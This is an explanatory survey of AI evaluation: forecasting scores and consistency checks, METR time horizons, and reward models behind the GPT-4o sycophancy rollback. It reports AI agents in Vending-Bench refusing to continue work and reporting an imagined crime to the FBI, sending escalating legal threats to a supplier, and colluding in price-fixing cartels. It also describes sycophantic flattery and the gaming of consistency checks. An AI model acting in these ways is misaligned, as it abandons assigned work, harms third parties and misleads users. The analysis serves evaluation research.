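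Leaderboards have a different weakness, which also affects live tests. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an expected score of 0.5. The gambler's expected score is worse, as it should be under a proper scoring rule, but the gambler still has a 50% chance of beating every honest rival. If many systems compete and people look only at the winner, they may well pick a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since such luck is unlikely to last.

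An average Brier score also gives little weight to rare events. In one example, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on the rare events lowers the average from 0.149 to 0.125. A forecaster who simply assigns 5% to each rare event, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. The first forecaster might be far more useful to someone worried about wars or pandemics.

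Training on past questions can also leak answers, because a later outcome can reveal an earlier one. If a model trains on an election result before forecasting the primaries, the result gives away one of the primary winners. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then trains on outcomes up to shortly before each event it forecasts, so it practises only short-range forecasting.

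### Questions too distant to score

A question about 2040 can't be scored until 2040, when the model that answered it will be obsolete. Developers therefore train and test on questions that resolve soon. In *Do Your Own Research*, every forecast precedes its outcome by 7 to 90 days. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents on replayed real events, gave them 60 questions to follow for 31 days and scored only the 35 that resolved in that time.

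Scoring the long-term questions that happen to resolve early would make matters worse, because training on those scores would teach a model to overstate probabilities. Take 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2040?", each with a true probability of 30%. After a year, perhaps five of the events have happened. Only those five questions have resolved, all of them as yes. A forecaster who gave the true probability of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 on them, while one who said 90% gets a better score of 0.01.

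Short questions may also fail to test what matters over longer periods. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for the next three months. However, a forecaster might think a government has a 1% chance of falling each month when the chance is actually 2%.

| Horizon | True chance of survival | Forecast | Expected extra Brier score |
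|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 97% | 0.0008 |
| 5 years | 30% | 55% | 0.062 |

The scoring penalty for the same mistake is over 70 times as large at five years as at three months, when it is so small that hardly any tournament would detect it.

Little direct evidence shows whether AI forecasters' skill carries over to long horizons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. That is mildly encouraging, but these were crowd forecasts, and good overall calibration could hide poor results on the questions with the longest horizons.

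Other changes in the type of question have hurt AI forecasters. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won. Long-range planning depends heavily on such questions. Both people and AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. This miss proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

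Researchers could test longer horizons with models trained only on old text. *Reading or Remembering?* uses a family of models with fixed training dates to check for leaks. A model trained on nothing written after 2016 could forecast events in 2026, and its forecasts could be scored immediately. But such a model would probably be much weaker than current ones, so its failures might be weak evidence about theirs.

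### What a contradiction costs

An evaluator can check whether forecasts agree with one another without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass by March and, in a separate query, 0.5 that it won't. A bettor who trusts both forecasts would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes by March and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.10, receives $1 and loses $0.10 whatever happens.

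The Brier score also penalises this contradiction. Replacing the two forecasts with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total score whether or not the bill passes:

| Forecasts for A and not-A | Total if A happens | Total if A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for any set of incoherent forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. If a set is already coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every outcome. The theorem holds for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, including the log score.

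A picture makes the Brier case easy to see. Plot the forecast for A on one axis and the forecast for not-A on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the line where the two add up to 1, and so do the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Moving (0.6, 0.5) straight to the nearest point on the line, (0.55, 0.45), brings it closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the saving is the square of the distance moved:

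0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005

In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + e, the bettor's sure loss is e, but removing the contradiction lowers the total Brier score by only e²/2. Shrinking the contradiction from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the bettor's loss by a factor of 10 and the Brier penalty by a factor of 100, so the score penalises contradiction only slightly. If the bill's true probability is 0.7, changing the coherent pair from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the expected total by 0.04, eight times as much as removing the 0.1 contradiction did. A developer who trains on Brier scores will gain far more from better information than from consistency.

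There may also be no penalty, because most benchmarks ask about A without asking about its opposite. If the only question is whether the bill passes, and it does, then lowering the forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 to remove the contradiction makes the score worse. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total score over all the related questions.

### Ten rules and an arbitrage measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from prediction platforms and others written from news articles, then had a language model write logically related questions. Each forecaster answered every question separately, and the team checked the answers against ten consistency rules.

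To measure how badly a set of answers breaks a rule, they calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, in a market that pays according to the log score. For forecasts p of A and q of not-A, this comes to

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is the improvement that Predd's theorem guarantees, measured with the log score instead of the Brier score. It is zero if p + q = 1. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, it is about 0.01, which the team used as the threshold for failing a check. When the sum misses 1 by the same amount, V is larger for more extreme probabilities. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that misses 1 by 0.1, but their V is 0.057, over five times as high. This makes sense because a 1% forecast is a much stronger statement than a 50% one.

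The team then compared the average violation with the Brier score across forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Rule | Requirement | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same answer to a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
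| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
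| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All rules together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Both conditional rules did well on both sets of questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for this than for a single high correlation, since some of twenty correlations from a small group of forecasters would be high by luck. A forecaster who gives a party a 0.6 chance of winning, and a tax cut a 0.5 chance if the party wins, must give a 0.3 chance to both happening. Getting this right takes some understanding of how the events are connected.

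There may also be a simpler reason. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation and paraphrase, but conveys no information. It fails both conditional rules, which involve multiplying probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster that stays close to 50% can therefore look consistent on the easier checks but not on the conditional ones.

The overall correlations probably reflect general ability in part, because better models tend to be better at everything. A model's error rate on the college part of MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules together. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how much the answers differ from the random scatter of a consistent forecaster, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency seems to be informative about forecasting in particular,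 but using it to choose between two similar systems calls for caution.

Even good models often made contradictory forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions and 56% of the paraphrase checks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and de Neufville writes that forecasting agents now follow the rule that probabilities add up to 100%.

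### Correcting forecasts for consistency

Finding the trader's best bets also produces a corrected set of forecasts, such as 0.55 and 0.45 in the example above. Paleka and colleagues used this correction to build a forecaster that prompts GPT-4o-mini with related questions, corrects its answers and reports the corrected answer to the original question. They repeated the correction up to four times.

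The corrected forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. This is compatible with Predd's theorem, which applies to the total score over all the related questions, whereas the team wanted a better answer to one of them. Correction can make that answer worse if the mistake was in the other forecast.

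Even the targeted rule can be hard to satisfy completely. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first answer against the second gives about 0.55, and correcting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the corrected answers still differ.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained directly for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, a case of Goodhart's law. They suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail. This would make it harder for the model to just memorize a few rules, but forecasts based on a consistent but false picture of the world can still pass every logical check. For example, a forecaster who underestimates AI progress can give low probabilities to every breakthrough, high probabilities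 to their negations, and even lower probabilities to two breakthroughs happening together. All of these forecasts may be badly wrong even though they satisfy all ten rules.

No additional rule of logic can fix this, because of the second half of Predd's theorem. For any coherent set of forecasts and any rival set, the coherent set scores better in at least one possible outcome. Only evidence about the world can show that this outcome is unlikely.

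Some of that evidence for long-dated questions will arrive in 2028. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of that year and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can compare each model's consistency with its accuracy over several years and see whether the correlation from questions lasting a few months still holds.

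## Agents that run a simulated business for months

The Brier score penalizes contradictory forecasts only slightly, but they can do much more harm to an agent that acts on them. An agent that wrongly concludes that a delivery has arrived, and then that the supplier has cheated it, may spend weeks writing threats instead of selling. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a test that exposes such failures. Their company, Andon Labs, has AI agents run a simulated vending machine for months and measures how much money they make.

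### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with 12 slots. It has to find wholesalers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the time of year, with random noise added. A second AI agent follows the first agent's instructions to do physical jobs, such as filling the slots.

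None of these jobs is hard, but the agent has to keep doing them. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. At each step the agent receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save and look up notes. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

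### The 2025 results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person played for five hours through a chat interface. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
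| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476, which is the starting money minus 12 daily fees. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average of $572 comes from one good run and four that failed within days.

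The score can also favor an agent that sells nothing, because an agent that gives up early pays fewer fees. GPT-4o sold 258 products on average and still finished with less than Sonnet did in a run where it sold none. Counting stock as wealth can also inflate the score. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not Sonnet's best run.

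### How the runs broke down

Most failures began when an agent told its assistant to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. The agent gave this instruction on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, but the goods sometimes arrived later that day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the email that confirms delivery, but it often turned to something unrelated instead.

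In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. Its emails at first gave 30 days' notice of legal action, and later one second's. o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of using the command format, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

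Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that full memory does not by itself explain the agents' breakdowns. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and the correlation across nine models was only 0.167.

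The correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days, although its memory would not have filled until day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day takes longer to fill its memory and also gets further through the calendar.

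More informative evidence comes from a direct experiment in which GPT-4o mini agents had a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, but they should have done better if forgetting were the main problem. The experiment covered only one small model, with five runs per setting. However, the delivery mistake also suggests that forgetting wasn't the main problem, since the agents usually had the relevant email available and misread what it implied.

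### The current version

Version 2 of the benchmark runs for a simulated year and scores only the money in the account at the end, which removes both oddities of the original score. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, assuming it makes $206 a day for 302 days. Nobody has earned this much in the simulation, and the best models earn only a small fraction of it.

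Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance isn't directly comparable with $63,000, because rivals on the same street take customers and push prices down.

The best models thus seem able to keep a business going for a simulated year, whereas in 2025 every model, on average, stopped selling before the end of its run. When it released version 2, Andon Labs judged that models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skills needed for a top score, such as finding cheap suppliers and bargaining with them. Backlund and Petersson would call their benchmark solved if earnings were consistently high and varied little between runs. The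 published score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show how much earnings vary between them.

A money score can also reward behaviour that a real business owner would not want. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still earned less than expected. The same model did very well at speeding up the training of small language models, so skill at long technical projects may not carry over to running a shop.

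*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It was designed partly to address this problem, and it also measures separate parts of the operation. Other recent benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions. A low balance could come from one missed delivery in March or from slightly bad prices all year, and these problems would need different fixes.

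### Step accuracy and run length

Vending-Bench is hard partly because a run has so many steps. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs them, as in LeCun's formula for text, an agent that gets each step right with probability p has even odds of completing a run of n steps when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Run length with even odds | Chance of completing 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
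| 99% | 69 steps | about 0% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 14% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 82% |

A test of single steps barely distinguishes an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right from one that gets 99.99% right. An evaluator who tried 1,000 steps with each would expect one error from the first and 0.1 from the second, and could easily see none from either. Over a whole Vending-Bench run, though, the first agent would usually fail and the second would usually succeed.

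The formula also shows how much it matters that agents correct their errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the run length at which it has even odds of avoiding such damage rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, but a score for single steps doesn't measure whether the agent corrects its errors. In Vending-Bench, mistaking the delivery date did almost no harm in itself, and the damage came from what the agents did next.

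### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's chance of error stays constant over a long task. To remove the need for planning or outside knowledge, they gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

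To test whether this was simply an effect of longer input, the team rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even though the amount of text stayed the same. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it.

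A language model is more likely to make a mistake when the text it is continuing already contains many. Next-token training rewards this because, in the training data, a document full of errors usually continues with more of them. The same tendency could explain why Haiku's emails became more extreme, since each new threat followed a long series of earlier ones. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Vending-Bench runs.

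Assuming independence therefore overestimates how well models that answer immediately will perform, but it may underestimate recent agents, which reason at length and can check their work. The running-total task can't measure how much checking helps in a business, where the agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

An agent may fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task repeatedly. For squared error, the standard formula is

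average error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, all of it from variance. The two models get the same average score, although a developer could correct the second by averaging its answers.

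Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". On all the tasks and leading models they tested, incoherence was higher when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be less incoherent on easy tasks but more incoherent in several harder settings. The researchers therefore expect future failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

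However, the inconsistent share of error can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the share rises from 40% to 67%. The measure also compares separate attempts, so it does not show whether an agent keeps to its own decisions within a single run. For example, an agent that overspends its budget in the same week of every run would count as perfectly coherent.

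Vending-Bench has examples of both inconsistent and systematic errors. The 2025 breakdowns were mostly inconsistent, since the same model could make a good profit in one run and sell nothing in the next. If Claude Fable 5 did form cartels in most runs, that error was systematic. Averaging several runs doesn't help here, because a business can't place five different orders and keep only the average.

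### METR's time horizon

METR measures long tasks in another way. Its time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. People first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program checks the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

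ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, it is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The 80% horizon for the same agent is only 26 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the level of reliability.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task. Running a shop is different because each order affects what the agent can do later.

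The two measures complement each other because METR's tasks get harder as they get longer, while Vending-Bench is a long series of easy steps. The person who played Vending-Bench got through 67 days in five hours, so a full year at that pace would take about 27 hours. That is close to the longest tasks in METR's older test suite, but the time a person needs would be a poor guide to how hard an agent finds these tasks.

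The horizon is also a weak test of the step formula, because the risk of failure per step can differ between tasks. Suppose the risk is 2% for half of all tasks and 0.1% for the other half. The average success rate is then 66% for tasks of 50 steps and 30% for tasks of 500 steps. If every task had the same constant risk, a 66% success rate at 50 steps would imply only 1.5% at 500. The rate is higher because nearly all the successes at 500 steps come from the easier tasks, but it could be mistaken for a sign that agents become more reliable during a task.

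Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ in difficulty for an AI system. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's data to study whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. It has to assume that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, because success rates at different lengths can't distinguish a risk that changes during a task from a mix of tasks that changes with length.

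### Measuring the newest models

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. In January, Cotra forecast that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

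The interval is so wide because the agent passed nearly all the tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent often fails, and METR had few of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR released a harder suite of tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task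 is expensive.

### Statistical criticisms

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether an equal rise in the time horizon always means an equal improvement. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Instead of assuming this relationship, they estimated it from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises roughly as METR assumes.

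An agent that improves slightly can therefore cross the flat region quickly. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two methods by using each to predict agents' success on tasks left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, and their models had better average scores on all 12 measures.

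The runs were also less independent than a simple model assumes. If each attempt at a task succeeded independently with the fitted probability, about 60% of agents' sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent thus tends to get the same result each time it tries a particular task, so repeating tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests.

These findings don't overturn the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of the agents' abilities without converting them into human time, the graph looked almost identical to METR's after rescaling. They are more concerned about longer tasks, where difficulty might again rise slowly or suddenly start rising steeply, and METR's assumption would hide either pattern.

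The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats these times as exact and ignores people who failed. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

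The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 shifts the whole trend by the equivalent of about four months at the current rate, without changing its slope. But ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias that grows with difficulty. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the graph suggests.

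It is unclear how much of the trend carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a capability index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which would put the extrapolated horizons at roughly six to nine hours.

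Part of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks, while an employee's request may depend on old conversations and unfamiliar code. If the gap stayed at 33 times, agents' performance on real work would lag the benchmark by only about 18 months at the current doubling time. But according to Faisal, Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. If it keeps growing, the benchmark's doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly agents will take over longer real projects.

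METR's new suite includes a few tasks without an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers might use, and staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because someone has to read and judge every attempt.

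## Assistants trained to predict approval, and their effects on users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after the release began. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings, and the users who tried it before release had liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

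The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reinforcement learning can use several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

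Suppose, for example, that a user wants to put all their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer might get 2 points from the main signal and 0 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering one might get 1 and 3.

| Weights (main, thumbs) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60%, 40% | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the main signal still scores the honest answer higher, but training now reinforces the flattering one. OpenAI doesn't give its real weights.

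Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

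In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. In a second explanation a few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to block a release over problems such as deception even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

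### How a reward model predicts approval

No program can check whether advice about a friendship or a career is good. Developers therefore collect people's judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and its probability that the person will prefer answer A to answer B is

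P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function, which also appears in the capability index. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Training minimizes log loss, which here is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule. If 73% of people would choose response A over response B, the reward model's expected loss is lowest, at 0.58, when it gives A a reward about one point higher than B's. A reward model therefore forecasts people's choices, and developers can test it on choices they kept out of training.

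The reward model's loss uses the same logarithm as next-token loss, but instead of predictions of existing text, it scores predictions of which of two answers a person will prefer just after reading both. It doesn't measure whether the person regrets following the preferred answer a month later.

The reward model's scores then serve as the assistant's reward in reinforcement learning. The assistant can earn a higher reward by giving better advice or by making ordinary advice sound better. Even a reward model that perfectly predicts people's choices will give flattery a high reward if people tend to prefer it.

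Approval is still a useful signal. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and people can easily tell when an answer is rude or off topic. They are much worse at judging facts they can't check and consequences they haven't seen yet.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Another problem with testing on old data is that an assistant may change the people who use it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

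Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions, then the loss that matters is

performative risk = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, so data collected under an old model can't show how well a new one will do.

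Perdomo and colleagues work through a case with a biased coin, whose mathematics also fits the bank. Suppose the bank used to give every struggling firm a forecast of 50% and the same interest rate, and 70% of them defaulted. It now sets each firm's rate according to its forecast p, and the chance of default becomes

q = 0.6 + 0.2p

On the old data, 70% is the best possible forecast. But when the bank acts on it, 74% of the firms default. The bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 74%, which raises defaults to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because further retraining leaves the model unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data don't change too much when the model does.

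The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet another forecast gets a better Brier score:

| Forecast | Firms that default | Expected Brier score on old data | Expected Brier score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74.0% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75.0% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 83% | 76.7% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The exaggerated forecast scores worst on the old data but best in use, because it pushes more firms into default and so makes the outcome easier to predict. A system trained on its score in use could therefore improve that score by making people more predictable in ways that harm them. Retraining on new data doesn't reliably prevent bad results either. In one example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), repeated retraining settles on the model with the highest loss of all, when the loss includes the effects of the model's own predictions.

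*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys remedies, including retraining in smaller steps to avoid large jumps. These can help a model stabilize, but stable forecasts from a bank do not help the firms that defaulted because it charged them a high interest rate.

The same could happen with an assistant, though the assistant's effects on users are harder to write as a formula. Someone who receives praise from it every day may come to expect praise and give a frank answer a thumbs-down. The new ratings would then favour more flattery, and a reward model trained on them would predict them well. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it is poor evidence of whether this happens, and ratings from before an update can't rule it out.

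### Ratings given after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes asking evaluators to choose between answers after they have seen what each one led to. A reward model can use the same formula as before, but it learns to predict these later choices.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences with a language model. In their main experiment, an assistant advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the assistant could see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the result of the purchase and judged the advice. Training used 10,000 comparisons.

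The team also scored how good each purchase really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 scored 0.8.

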